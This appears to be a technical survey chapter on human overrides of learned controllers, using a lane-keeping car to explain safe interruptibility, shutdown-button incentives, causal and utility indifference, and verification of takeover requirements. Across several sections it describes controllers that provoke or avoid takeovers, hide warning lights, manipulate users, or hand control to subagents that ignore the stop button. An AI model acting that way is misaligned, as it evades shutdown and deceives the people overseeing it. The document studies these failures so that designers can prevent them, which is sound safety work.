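El Mhamdi and colleagues offer two solutions. If each car observes all the others' actions, it can learn values for combinations of actions, and Q-learning updates no longer depend on which cars were interrupted. Otherwise, each car needs a signal whenever any car is interrupted, and its training discards those steps.

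Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding interrupted experience is likely to bias the learner, and El Mhamdi and colleagues agree that it can. If people marked only the steps that ended in a certain state as interrupted, discarding those steps would make the state look unreachable. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that their method avoids this problem when interruptions affect only the choice of action, not the outcome of that action. A driver who takes over because she sees a gust coming would break this condition, and discarding her takeovers would leave too few gusts in the record.

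### Learning from takeovers

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has written a correct reward function, so training loses nothing by ignoring an override. Many robot builders have no such function, or have only a success-or-failure signal at the end of the task. An override is then some of the best evidence they have about what the robot should do.

The most direct approach is to imitate the human. In HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to take over, and the robot learns to reproduce her corrections. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) applies this method to several robots at once. The log records whether the policy or a human supplied each action, and only human actions serve as training targets. A filter reduces the influence of actions around a takeover, when operators may hesitate or move abruptly. Trained this way, the lane-keeping controller would learn to request the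 nervous driver's −2 at position 1, regardless of the reward.

How well this works depends on how good the corrections are. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, for about 200,000 steps in total. They tended to step in when the robot had made no progress for a while, rather than because of a single bad action. Their corrections were often worse than their own demonstrations of the task, and sometimes followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side.

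The Q-OIL method uses human takeovers as hints about which actions to try. It stores the action the human executed and adds a fixed bonus to the reward for that step. The policy learns partly by imitating these corrections and partly by maximising estimated reward, including the bonus.

The bonus could easily teach the controller to provoke takeovers. Suppose that steering in time is worth 8, and letting the car drift until the driver grabs the wheel is worth 3. If training added a bonus of 6 to the takeover and passed it back to the preceding step, drifting would be worth 9, and the controller would learn to prefer it. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of action values. The first uses only the task reward, and both estimates take the value of later steps from it. The second adds the bonus only at the takeover step, so drifting keeps its value of 3.

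Like Virtual Sarsa, Q-OIL estimates what comes next by drawing the next action from the robot's own policy, so the estimate doesn't assume future rescues by the human. Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10–50% higher than competing methods, in simulation and on real robots. They argue that the bonus creates no lasting bias because takeovers become rare as the robot improves. That argument wouldn't hold if a driver kept grabbing the wheel however well the car drove.

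Other methods penalize the robot when a human takes over. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one called RLIF, which gives a negative reward at the start of each takeover, so the human's corrections don't have to be good. This deliberately trains the robot to avoid overrides, which is what safe interruptibility is meant to prevent. If people take over only when the robot drives badly, learning to avoid takeovers may be the same as learning to drive well.

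A policy can often avoid interventions without learning the intended task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows this with a simulated lander, where the supervisor triggers an emergency stop if the craft descends too fast near the ground. A policy can avoid the stop by landing gently or by never approaching the ground, and RLIF learned to stay away from the ground. If the supervisor instead stopped every action that differed from the best one, only the best policy would avoid all the stops, but most supervisors give much less information than that.

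Pronovost and colleagues propose RIFT, which also gives a reward of −1 for each stop but penalises the new policy for departing from an earlier one. Training then favours ways to avoid being stopped that resemble the robot's earlier behaviour. In their example, RIFT landed the craft. It needs an earlier policy that already does something useful, and the stops can then correct that policy's mistakes.

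## Overrides the controller can anticipate

Training can adapt a controller's requests to the people who override it. For example, the reward-maximising controller learned to request −0.9 so that the test driver would leave the wheel alone. A causal model with the fixed rule c := −0.5 · o would get that driver's effect wrong, because the rule the controller learns depends on how she overrides. Replacing only the equation for a is not enough if the controller, or the process that trains it, can respond to the override in advance.

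### A variable for the policy

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by making the policy a variable in the model. Its causal games are causal models in which one or more agents choose the values of some variables to maximise a payoff. The paper "mechanises" a game by giving every ordinary variable an extra parent, called its mechanism variable. For a variable that an agent chooses, the mechanism variable is the decision rule, which determines how the agent picks an action from what it observes. For any other variable, it is the set of probabilities that link the variable to its ordinary parents.

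Arrows may then run from other mechanism variables into a decision rule. They represent what the agent takes into account when it chooses a policy.

Suppose a car approaches a bend and its controller requests either a fast or a slow speed. The driver takes over with probability q, which is the mechanism variable for the switch h. Let Π be the controller's decision rule. If the graph has an arrow from q to Π, a change in q can affect both how often the driver takes over and which speed the controller requests. Without that arrow, it affects only how often the driver takes over.

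The model also needs an assumption about how agents choose their rules, which Hammond and colleagues call a rationality relation. The usual assumption is that each agent picks a best response to everyone else's policy. Several rules can be equally good, so the relation may allow more than one, and the model then gives a set of possible outcomes rather than a single prediction. One therefore has to ask what happens in all of these outcomes, or in at least one.

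### Overrides before and after the policy is chosen

The controller gets a reward of 10 for driving fast into the bend if the driver leaves the controls alone. If she takes over at speed, the manoeuvre is rough and the reward is −2. Driving slowly gives a reward of 6 whether or not she takes over. With no overrides, the best policy is to drive fast.

Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the driver takes over. If the controller's policy was fixed before the takeovers began, the car still drives fast and earns 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · (−2) = 4 on average, instead of the 10 that the policy was chosen to earn. If the policy is chosen with the takeovers taken into account, the car drives slowly and earns 6.

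| | Driver takes over half the time | Driver never takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Policy chosen for a road without takeovers (fast) | 4 | 10 |
| Policy chosen for takeovers half the time (slow) | 6 | 6 |

Hammond and colleagues call an intervention post-policy if it comes after the agents have chosen their policies and pre-policy if it comes before. The driver's takeovers lose 6 points in the post-policy case and 4 in the pre-policy case, although she does the same thing in both. Whether an intervention is pre-policy or post-policy is a separate question from whether it is a bypass or a change of input. A takeover that cuts the arrow from c to a is a bypass in either case, but in the pre-policy case it has also changed the rule that produces c.

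Driving fast earns an average reward of 10 − 12q, so the slow policy is better whenever q is above one third. At exactly one third, both policies earn 6, so an optimal controller may or may not slow the car down.

In the lower right cell of the table, the controller slows down because it expects takeovers, so the driver never has to carry out the threat. This gives her a reason to commit to a rule in advance. If she wants a slow approach, she can announce that she will take over 40% of the time, which lowers the value of driving fast to 5.2. In causal games, such a commitment is an intervention on her own decision rule that the other agent can see. It works only as long as the controller expects her to keep to it. If training continues without any takeovers, the controller will go back to driving fast.

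Training determines a learned controller's policy, but whether an override during training is pre-policy depends on the training objective as well as the timing. Langlois and Everitt's results for modified-action processes imply that a controller trained by Q-learning on executed actions would drive fast even if the driver had taken over half the time throughout training.

A controller can also adapt without retraining if it receives information about overrides. Suppose it has an input that reports q, and training has produced the rule "drive fast if q is below one third, otherwise slowly". If the driver announces that she will take over half the time, she changes this input to one half, and the controller drives slowly. When she carries out a takeover, she bypasses the controller.

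### Four primitive interventions, and agents who see only some of them

Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend this framework to interventions that some agents know about and others don't. They build every intervention from four primitive ones, which have these counterparts in the lane-keeping car:

- Fixing an ordinary variable: the driver forces a = −2, or adds a steady push so that a := c − 1.
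- Fixing a mechanism variable: an engineer installs the policy c := −o.
- Adding an ordinary variable: an engineer fits a switch h that can disconnect the controller from the steering.
- Removing an ordinary variable: an engineer takes out the instruction line s.

They prove that each of these is a valid intervention and that any valid intervention can be broken down into them. They use "intervention" to mean any operation that turns the set of probability distributions a game can produce into another such set, which is much broader than Pearl's do-operator. Fixing a variable isn't needed as a primitive, since one can remove the variable and add a new one in its place, but they keep it for convenience.

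An intervention on an ordinary variable can also change which mechanisms matter to an agent. Mishra and colleagues use a game in which workers decide whether to go to university and a firm decides whom to hire after seeing only their education. The firm's best hiring rule depends on how workers choose, because a degree is informative only if hard-working and lazy people differ in how often they get one. If someone forces every worker to attend, a degree carries no information, so the firm has no reason to consider the workers' policy.

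If a driver holds the wheel on every trip and the controller's training takes this into account, the controller's steering requests never affect where the car goes. Training for lane position then doesn't favor one rule for making those requests over another. If the bypass lasts long enough, the controller can end up with an arbitrary policy, which will steer the car once the driver lets go.

In Mishra and colleagues' definition, an intervention is visible to an agent if the agent can adapt its policy to it. Interventions are fully post-policy for an agent who sees none of them and fully pre-policy for one who sees them all. For cases in between, the paper's method applies the changes in a chosen order, computes each agent's policy when the game matches what that agent can see, and then holds that policy fixed. The sequence may include undoing a change, so that one agent reacts to it and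 the next does not. The calculation is intractable in general, so it is practical only for small games.

Their Prisoner's Dilemma example shows how much it can matter who knows about a rule change. Alice and Bob each either stay silent or betray the other. They get one year in jail each if both stay silent and two years each if both betray. If only one betrays, that person goes free and the other gets five years. Ordinarily both betray, for a total of four years. Now someone changes the rules so that both go free if both stay silent, and tells only Alice. Staying silent is now a reasonable choice for her, but Bob still betrays. If she chooses between silence and betrayal with equal probability, the average total is ½ · 5 + ½ · 4 = 4.5 years. The more generous rule adds half a year on average because only Alice knows about it.

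The average is the same if someone tells Alice about the new rule but cancels it before Bob chooses. Bob never stays silent, so the changed payoff never applies, and only Alice's expectation matters. The driver who announces takeovers but never makes them affects the controller in the same way.

### A stop button that the controller can influence

In the bend example, the driver flips a coin to decide whether to take over, so the controller can adapt to the takeovers but can't affect whether they happen. A real driver reacts to what she sees, and the controller's actions affect what she sees, so they can also affect whether she takes over.

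Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, model this with two decisions by the AI system, one before and one after a person can ask it to shut down. The causal path is

first decision → person's request → second decision → shutdown → the person's utility

where utility is a number for how good the outcome is for the person. The first arrow is what makes the problem hard. By its first decision, the system can influence whether a request comes at all, for instance by shaping what the person knows. By its second, it can obey or ignore the request.

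Once the lane model includes the driver's reasons, the controller can affect the causes of the stop instruction s, but s still works only through the controller's rule. A bypass adds an arrow directly from the request to the shutdown, as when pressing the button cuts power to the steering motor. Carey and Everitt separate the second decision from the shutdown partly to represent this case. They also want to represent a system that can no longer stop itself because it has passed its work to other systems, which they call subagents.

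A bypass stops the controller from choosing whether to obey. But it leaves the arrow from the first decision to the request in place, so the controller can still hide whatever would have made the driver press the button. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that this difficulty is general. Under seemingly innocuous conditions, agents will often try to prevent or cause the button press, even when this requires a sacrifice.

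### Making the controller indifferent to the button

One response is to change the objective so that the controller gains nothing by influencing the button. Suppose that a completed trip earns a task reward of 10, and that pressing the button always stops the main controller. A separate stop reward is 0 if the car stops after a press and −100 if it doesn't. On its first move, the controller can do one of four things:

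- drive on as usual;
- hide a warning light, which takes some effort and costs 1;
- report a fault that the driver can't see, which causes a delay and costs 1;
- hand the steering to a second controller that drives slightly better, worth 1 more, but ignores the button.

The last three columns give each move's value under the task reward alone and under two objectives meant to produce indifference.

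| First move | Task reward if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Task reward alone | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 10 | 50% | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Hide the light | 9 | 10% | 8.1 | 9 | 9 |
| Report the fault | 9 | 90% | 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| Use a second controller | 11 | 50% | 11 | 11 | −89 |

With the task reward alone, hiding the light is better than driving on because it makes a press less likely. The second controller is better still because it lets the car complete the trip whether or not anyone presses.

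**Utility indifference** pays the controller compensation for being stopped. If someone presses the button, the controller gets the stop reward plus a payment equal to

E[task reward | not pressed] − E[stop reward | pressed],

where E means the average. A press therefore leaves it exactly as well off, on average, as no press would have. Hiding the light now only costs 1, so the controller drives on rather than hide it. But the payment also refunds the penalty for not stopping. With the second controller, it comes to 11 − (−100) = 111, which turns the −100 into 11. The objective still favours a car that nobody can stop.

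**Causal indifference**, which Carey and Everitt attribute to a 2016 proposal by Jessica Taylor, scores each plan in two imagined worlds and adds the results:

E[task reward | do(not pressed)] + E[stop reward | do(pressed)]

The second controller scores 11 in the world without a press and −100 in the world with one, for a total of −89. The causally indifferent controller rejects it and drives on. It prepares for a press but doesn't try to cause or prevent one.

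The two objectives also differ in whether they condition on the button or intervene on it. Suppose the road is equally likely to be clear or jammed, and the task reward is 10 if it is clear and 2 if it is jammed, for an average of 6. The controller can, without losing any reward, arrange for an alarm that makes the driver press the button exactly when there is a jam. The button is then left unpressed only when the road is clear, so E[task reward | not pressed] rises to 10, and a controller with utility indifference will set up the alarm. The increase comes entirely from leaving jams out of the average, since the alarm doesn't clear any. Under do(not pressed), the button carries no information about the road, so the average stays at 6 and the controller gains nothing from the alarm.

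Carey and Everitt describe both kinds of agent as imagining that their first decision doesn't influence the request. This overstates the effect of utility indifference, which removes the motive to change how often people press the button but can leave a motive to change when they press it.

Conditioning also fails if a press never happens, because there are then no presses to average over, but an intervention is still defined. Carey and Everitt's result for utility indifference therefore assumes that each instruction has some chance of occurring under every policy, while their result for causal indifference doesn't need this assumption.

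### Two subagents that disagree about the button

John Wentworth and David Lorell propose dividing the two imagined worlds between two subagents of one agent. One subagent pursues the task and plans as if do(not pressed) were true, while the other pursues shutdown and plans as if do(pressed) were true. The agent takes an action only if both subagents agree on it, and otherwise takes a default action.

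The first subagent acts as if the button will certainly stay unpressed, so it expects to lose nothing by promising the second full control if the button is pressed. The second acts as if a press is certain, and likewise promises the first full control if there is no press. Once the button's state is known, one of them takes full control, so the agent works on its task until the button is pressed and then shuts down.

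Before that point, each subagent can veto anything it considers worse than the default. If the default is to drive on, the shutdown subagent vetoes the second controller because it would leave the car moving after a press. It would do this even if the penalty for not stopping were only 0.5, although the second controller would still score higher under causal indifference, since 11 − 0.5 is more than 10. With vetoes, a large gain for one goal can't outweigh a small loss for the other unless the two subagents trade.

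*Nash bargaining between subagents doesn't solve the shutdown problem*, a reply to the proposal, points out that Wentworth and Lorell don't specify how the subagents would reach agreement. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this and add that much depends on the default action. If the default is to do nothing, and the shutdown subagent prefers no other option to that, it will veto every alternative.

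### What the do-operator leaves out

Hiding the light and reporting the fault get the same score under causal indifference. Each carries a penalty of 1, and the do-operator makes their opposite effects on the chance of a press irrelevant. A causally indifferent controller therefore has no incentive to deceive the driver or to inform her, and it won't report the fault if reporting carries any penalty at all.

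More generally, the objective protects only what comes after the variable that the do sets. Consider the chain from the driver's judgement to the brakes:

what she sees → her wish to stop → her hand → the button → the signal → the brakes

Under do(pressed), a plan scores badly if a press would fail to reach the brakes, so the controller has an incentive to keep the signal working. It has no incentive to keep the driver's hand free, because the intervention presses the button without her. Even locking the button in a cabinet would not change the score. If the designers instead intervene on her *wish* to stop, the hand and the button come after the intervention, so the controller has an incentive to keep them working too. What she sees would still be unprotected, because it comes before the wish. Intervening on a wish also requires a model of the driver in which the wish is a separate variable,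 which is much harder to specify than the state of a button.

Planning under do(not pressed) also leads the controller to accept bad bets. Suppose a bet gives the controller 1 point of task reward if nobody presses the button and takes away 10 points if somebody does. The chance of a press is 50%, so the bet loses 4.5 points on average. But under causal indifference the controller counts task reward only in the world where nobody presses, so it values the bet at 1 point and accepts. It would accept even if the driver's hand were already moving toward the button, because do(not pressed) removes the causal arrow from her hand to the button.

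The controller loses the points even though it might have no false beliefs, since it could predict presses accurately and ignore the prediction when it plans. In Wentworth and Lorell's version, the shutdown subagent could veto the bet, but only if its objective includes task reward, which the objective of a subagent designed to shut down might not.

*The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* proposes changing what the agent prefers instead of what it assumes about the button. The proposed agent has no preference between an outcome with a button press and one without, but it can still rank outcomes in which the press comes at the same time. Because the agent still treats the button as an ordinary input with its actual probability, it could in principle refuse the losing bet.

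### Shutdown instructability

The objectives above describe what a controller should maximise. Carey and Everitt also define what its behaviour should achieve, whatever its objective. A policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience.** The system shuts down with probability 1 under do(the person requests shutdown).
- **Vigilance.** With probability 1, the person requests shutdown whenever continuing is worse in expectation than stopping, given what she knows. She may also request it more often than necessary.
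- **Caution.** Shutting the system down would leave her with an average utility of at least 0, where 0 is a neutral outcome.

They prove that such a policy gives her an average utility of at least 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, as far as she can tell, she asks the system to stop and it does. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Her average utility is therefore at least what she would get by always stopping, which is 0 or more under the caution condition.

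For example, suppose letting the car continue is worth 2 to the driver on a good day and −8 on a bad one, good and bad days are equally likely, and stopping is worth 0. A car that always continues gives her −3 on average. If she can tell the days apart and the car obeys, she stops it on bad days and gets ½ · 2 + ½ · 0 = 1 on average. If she can't tell them apart, a vigilant driver always stops the car and gets 0. The guarantee holds in both cases, but the car is useful only if she can tell the days apart.

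Caution rules out a harmful case that obedience and vigilance allow. Suppose the controller disables the manual brakes, so that stopping it is now worth −20 to the driver. Continuing is worth −8 on the worst days, which is still better than stopping, so a vigilant driver never asks the car to stop. She gets −3 on average, even though the controller is obedient.

Obedience is defined using the do-operator, so it also covers requests that would never arise in practice. Carey and Everitt define a weaker form that requires the controller to obey only the requests that are actually made. A controller that would ignore the button meets this weaker condition if nobody ever presses it.

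A bypass can secure obedience without relying on the learned rule if it cuts off everything that could keep the car moving. But it does not secure vigilance or caution. Even with a perfectly reliable cut-off switch, a driver may not know when to use it, or the consequences of using it may be unacceptable.

The three conditions are stricter than requiring the system to stop whenever it should. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what the user says. It can shut down in exactly the right cases. But if the user comes to want only to be obeyed, the same chatbot yields a utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutting it down. They prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if the person does at least as well as with shutdown after *any* change in her values and behaviour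 that doesn't make her less vigilant. In this sense she is in control, and her outcome doesn't depend on the system's goals happening to match hers.

The definition still permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt note that a system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person wouldn't object, because letting the system continue would still be better than stopping it. The definition is also hard to turn into a training method. They propose maximising reward subject to the three conditions, but vigilance and caution depend on the person's true utility. Designers who knew that utility could have the system maximise it directly and would have much less need for a stop button.

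Causal indifference avoids this problem because it doesn't use her utility. Carey and Everitt prove that it produces a shutdown instructable policy if some obedient policy exists, the penalty for not stopping is large enough, and the policies it selects are cautious and leave the person vigilant. The last condition assumes much of what we would like to prove. In the table, the causally indifferent controller drives on without mentioning the fault, and whether the driver stays vigilant depends on how much of the danger she can see.

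### When a press is only evidence

The opposite approach is to treat the button purely as an input. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a system tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is, and learns about it from her actions. If she presses the button, that is evidence that she would be better off if the system stopped.

How much this evidence counts depends on what the system already believes. Keep the values of 2 and −8, and suppose the driver makes the right choice about the button 90% of the time on either kind of day. If the controller starts out thinking that good and bad days are equally likely, a press makes a bad day 90% likely. Continuing is then worth 0.1 · 2 − 0.9 · 8 = −7, and the controller stops. If it starts out 99% confident that the day is good, the probability of a bad day after a press is

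(0.01 · 0.9) / (0.01 · 0.9 + 0.99 · 0.1) ≈ 0.083.

Continuing is worth about 1.17, so the controller drives on and ignores the button. This is the right decision if the 99% was justified, but if it was a mistake, the button has failed in the very situation it was meant for. Carey and Everitt likewise criticize such systems because they may ignore instructions if the person is less than rational or the system's initial beliefs are inaccurate.

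### Telling an imagined press from a real one

Under causal indifference, the controller plans as if button presses were set by an outside intervention. On the road, presses have causes, so a controller that behaves well under the imagined intervention might behave differently when a driver actually reaches for the button.

An agent that computes the formula exactly has nothing to detect, because the do-operation happens inside its own planning. The objection is stronger for a learned controller. Its engineers would probably train it in a simulator that forces the button down in some runs and keeps it up in others, regardless of what the simulated driver does. Training rewards good behaviour in those runs but doesn't directly determine what the controller does outside them.

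Setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing, so if the driver has already pressed the button, do(pressed) leaves the world as it is. Carey and Everitt's proof uses this fact to extend its conclusion about forced requests to real ones. A controller whose rule depends only on the button must therefore respond to forced and real requests in the same way.

But a controller with a camera on the driver can respond to more than the button. Suppose it has learned the rule "stop after a press, unless the driver reached for the button". If simulated drivers happen to reach for the button in 10% of the runs with a forced press, the rule fails in those runs and loses 0.1 · 100 = 10 points on average, which creates strong training pressure against it. If simulated drivers never reach for the button, the rule loses no points in training but fails every time on the road, where drivers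 reach for the button before pressing it.

Engineers can reduce this risk by giving simulated drivers ordinary reasons to press the button, and by forcing presses both in those runs and in others. But they can't be sure of removing every cue. For example, a simulated driver who looks relaxed just after an emergency stop might reveal that the press was forced. The experiments with prefilled text suggest that language models can sometimes, but not reliably, distinguish forced words from words they generated. The more a stop button depends on the learned rule, the more such cues matter. Cutting power to the motor stops the steering whether or not the controller can detect that the press was forced.

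## Writing requirements for an override

Engineers who fit a takeover button need to state what it must do in a way that can be checked. A common requirement for learned controllers is that they output a safe command for every input reading. In *Verisig*, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) distinguish this from a requirement on the closed loop, which covers every state that the controller and the machine can reach together from given starting states. They verified, for example, that a quadrotor steered by a neural network would reach its goal without hitting obstacles.

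For the lane-keeping controller, a requirement over inputs is easy to prove. Its rule is c := −0.5 · o, so any reading between −2 and 2 produces a command between −1 and 1. If the sensor sticks at −2, the controller requests +1 at every step, which is within the proven limits, and the car moves right until it leaves the road. A closed-loop proof would reveal this if the model included the stuck sensor. Neither proof covers the driver taking over unless the model also includes the takeover.

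### Four requirements for the lane-keeping car

Let u be 1 while the driver holds down the takeover button, and let h := u. The steering executes a := (1 − h) · c + h · m, as before, and the car is in its lane while it is within 2 metres of the centre. An override then needs to meet four requirements:

- **Effect.** Under do(h = 1, m = μ, c = κ), the executed action becomes μ within d steps and stays there while h = 1, for all values of μ and κ.
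- **No blocking.** Under do(u = 1), h is 1 and m is the command the driver gives at the wheel, whatever values anyone forces on the controller's outputs.
- **Lane keeping.** Under do(u = 1), with the driver steering, the car stays in its lane for T steps with probability at least p, from every state in a stated set.
- **Hand-back.** Under do(u = 1) for a period and do(u = 0) afterwards, the car still stays in its lane for T steps after the release, with probability at least p.

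The effect requirement involves forcing c as well as h because c takes only a few values in ordinary driving. Suppose a tenth of the controller's request leaks into the steering during a takeover, so that a = m + 0.1 · c. Near the lane centre, c might be 0.2, and the leak would move the car by 2 centimetres, which nobody would notice in a log. If an engineer forces c to 10, the leak moves the car by a metre.

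A proof of the effect requirement covers every command that any controller could output, so engineers don't have to look inside the network and can retrain it without repeating the proof. For the same reason, the proof doesn't show whether the controller drives well, and even a controller that always requests +1 passes. Checking the output limits of the rule c := −0.5 · o also doesn't show whether the takeover button is connected, because the limits are the same either way.

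The no-blocking requirement rules out a different fault. Drivers sometimes touch a button by accident, so engineers might let the controller output r = 1 when it classifies a touch as accidental, and set h := u · (1 − r). If the controller misclassifies a real takeover, h stays at 0 and the driver doesn't get control of the steering. The effect requirement still holds, because it applies only when h is 1. Proving that the steering commands are safe wouldn't reveal the fault either, because r isn't a steering command.

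Demanding that no causal path lead from the controller to h would be too strict, because the controller also affects what the driver sees. Forcing u cuts this path but leaves any path inside the car, such as the one through r. The requirement therefore doesn't stop a controller from hiding a warning light from the driver.

The lane-keeping requirement can't be met from every state. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car approaching an obstacle too fast for braking to prevent a collision. The paper uses the term "losing set" for the states from which an unsafe state is eventually unavoidable. No driver can keep a car safe from within the losing set, so the set of states that the requirement covers has to exclude it.

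A check of single commands can also miss entry into the losing set, because a command can lead to a state that is safe in itself but leaves no safe action afterwards. Kresse and colleagues' method repairs controllers that fail a check of all reachable states. It searches backwards for an earlier step at which a different action would have kept the system safe, then changes the controller only in the affected regions. A similar search could find the last moment at which a takeover can still succeed.

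Unlike the other requirements, hand-back depends heavily on the learned rule, because the controller is driving again. If the sensor is stuck at −2, the car will drift off the road after the driver lets go, even if the takeover worked perfectly. A proof over inputs helps, but it has to cover the controller's memory as well as its readings, because a long takeover can leave the memory in a state that normal driving never produces.

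An override can also leave the machine in a state that makes it unsafe to end the override. Peters and Halpern (2021), in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, describe a circuit whose capacitor breaks down if its charge exceeds 6. Without intervention, this happens just after time 4. If the operators ground the capacitor at time 4, its charge falls to 0, which prevents the immediate breakdown, but the circuit charges it again and it later exceeds 6 anyway. If they instead interrupt the current from time 3 to time 4, they can safely end the intervention because the charge stays nearly constant afterwards.

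### Delay, a failed switch and a limited motor

The effect requirement starts from the switch, with a = m as the required result. The lane-keeping and hand-back requirements start even earlier, when the driver presses the button. A requirement that started from do(a = m) would assume what it is supposed to establish, because do(a = m) describes a car in which the bypass already works. How much the starting point matters depends on the hardware.

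Suppose the sensor is stuck at −2, so the controller keeps requesting +1. In each step, there is a 2% chance that a gust pushes the car another metre to the right. Once the takeover takes effect, the driver steers by m := −x. The table shows the probability that the car stays in its lane.

| Delay before the takeover takes effect | Driver presses at x = 0 | Driver presses at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
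| None | 100% | 100% |
| One step | 100% | 98% |
| Two steps | 96% | 0% |

With a delay of two steps, the controller takes the car from 1 metre to 3 before the driver can act, so 1 metre is already in the losing set. Modelling the takeover as do(a = m) would give 100% in every row.

The proof over inputs helps with this calculation because it limits what the controller can request. For a car at or to the right of the centre, the worst request within the proven limits is +1, so the table holds for any requests within those limits. If the controller could request anything, one step of delay would be enough to lose the car.

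A switch can also fail. Suppose the takeover button doesn't work on one trip in 1,000, so h stays at 0 even though u is 1. A requirement covers this failure if it starts from do(u = 1), but not if it starts from do(h = 1). If these failures are unrelated to the sensor, a driver who presses at x = 1 with a delay of one step keeps the car in its lane with a probability of 0.999 · 0.98, or about 97.9%.

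But suppose the sensor and the button share a fuse. When it blows, the reading sticks at −2 and the button stops working. The button works on 99.9% of trips, but it fails whenever the sensor is stuck, which is when the driver needs it. Forcing c = +1 in a test would not reveal the problem, because it cuts the connection between c and the fuse. The fuse would be intact in nearly every test, and the takeover would succeed. To find the fault, an engineer has to pull the fuse. "Whatever c is" should therefore cover the causes of c as well as its values.

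The steering motor may limit the driver's commands as well as the controller's. If it can move the car by at most 1.5 metres per step, m = −2 gives a = −1.5, and the effect requirement is false as written. Engineers can restrict the requirement to commands the motor can carry out. Peters and Halpern give each causal model a list of allowed interventions, intuitively those that are feasible or meaningful. For this car, do(a = −2) would not be on the list, so a requirement that relied on it would be ill-formed.

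### A temporal logic with interventions

Temporal logics let engineers write requirements with operators such as "always" and "eventually", but usually for one fixed system. Kazemi and Paoletti (2022), in *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, introduce a logic called PCFTL that can also express a change to the system. Its main operator is written

I@t . P≥p(φ)

and states that φ would have a probability of at least p if someone had made the change I t steps ago. When t is 0, this is a claim about an intervention made now. When t is larger, it is a counterfactual claim about the recorded path. With t = 0 and no change, it is an ordinary statement of probability.

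The change is usually a new policy. If π is the policy in force and D is the driver's, the lane-keeping requirement could be

{π ← D}@0 . P≥0.98(G[0,50] lane)

where G[0,50] means "always during the next 50 steps". Read aloud: if the driver's policy replaced the controller's now, the car would stay in its lane for the next 50 steps with a probability of at least 98%. Replacing @0 with @5 moves the takeover five steps into the past. The 50 steps then start at that moment, so the formula covers five steps that have already happened and 45 that have not.

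Kazemi and Paoletti also define a "regret monitor", a formula meaning that if the policy in force failed to reach the required safety, the alternative would have reached it. For the car, the formula is false only if both the controller and the driver would have failed to reach it. A false result could mean that a takeover five steps ago would already have been too late.

Counterfactual claims are harder to evaluate here than in the gust example at the start, where the record determined the noise exactly. In a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, many noise values fit the same record. Suppose that an action of −1 keeps the car in its lane with 80% probability, and −2 with 90% probability. The car executed −1 and stayed in its lane. Given only these figures, the probability that it would also have stayed there after −2 could be anywhere from 87.5% to 100%, depending on how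 often gusts that push the car out of its lane under −2 would also do so under −1.

PCFTL settles this by assuming that an outcome would have stayed the same unless the change made some other outcome relatively more likely. The answer is then 100%, so a requirement of 95% would pass because of the assumption, not because of anything in the record. This problem doesn't affect claims about an intervention made now.

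In their main case study, Kazemi and Paoletti used four tasks on 6 × 6 grids, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. They trained one neural-network policy for 10 million steps and another, meant as a deliberately bad replacement, for only 200. They required a policy to finish within 50 steps with a probability of at least 90%. The trained policy met this requirement in all four tasks, but the replacement never did, whether it took over at the start or after ten steps. Deciding whether the requirement was met took at most 125 simulated runs in each case.

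These were easy cases because the two policies differ so much. The statistical test also allowed a 20% chance of passing a policy that succeeds only 88% of the time, but only a 5% chance of rejecting one that succeeds 92% of the time. Those settings would be risky for an override, and engineers checking a takeover would probably want a lower chance of wrongly passing it.

PCFTL doesn't test the effect requirement when the change is a new policy. The new policy's action takes effect immediately, so the formula above describes a car with a perfect bypass. To include a delay or a faulty button, the modeller has to add it to the states of the process. The modeller also has to represent the driver as a rule from states to actions, although no driver follows such a rule. Finkbeiner and Siber (2023), in *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics*, avoid causal models and evaluate counterfactuals in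 the alternative histories most similar to the recorded one. However, similarity alone doesn't show which of those histories a takeover would have produced.

### Setting modes and changing delays

A takeover is a sudden change in a system that otherwise moves continuously. Hybrid automata describe such systems with modes, each with its own rules of motion and conditions for leaving it. Peters and Halpern interpret these automata causally, treating the mode at each moment as a variable that someone can set. The possible outcomes of an intervention are then all histories that agree with it and otherwise follow the automaton's rules. For the car, setting the mode to "driver" from second 3 to second 8 represents a takeover followed by a hand-back.

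The example is a thermostat. The temperature starts at 20 with the heater off and falls by 0.1 per unit of time. With the heater on, it rises by 0.5 per unit of time. The heater may turn on below 19 and must be on below 18.

If someone sets the heater's mode to "on" at a single instant, the conditions Peters and Halpern state allow the heater to stay on for a while or go off again at once. A model of a takeover button therefore has to hold the mode for a period or include a rule that keeps it in place. Otherwise, the controller could take the car back immediately after the driver presses the button.

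Holding the heater off for 30 units causes a more serious problem. The temperature reaches 18 after 20 units, and the automaton doesn't allow the heater to be off below that. The intervention therefore has no outcomes, and any statement about "all outcomes" is true because there are none to contradict it. The lane-keeping requirement could fail in the same way. If a modeller writes "the car is in its lane" as a condition of the driver mode, every takeover that would end outside the lane disappears from the model, and the model meets the requirement. Demanding at least one outcome catches only the cases where all of them disappear, so it is safer to keep the desired result out of the automaton's rules.

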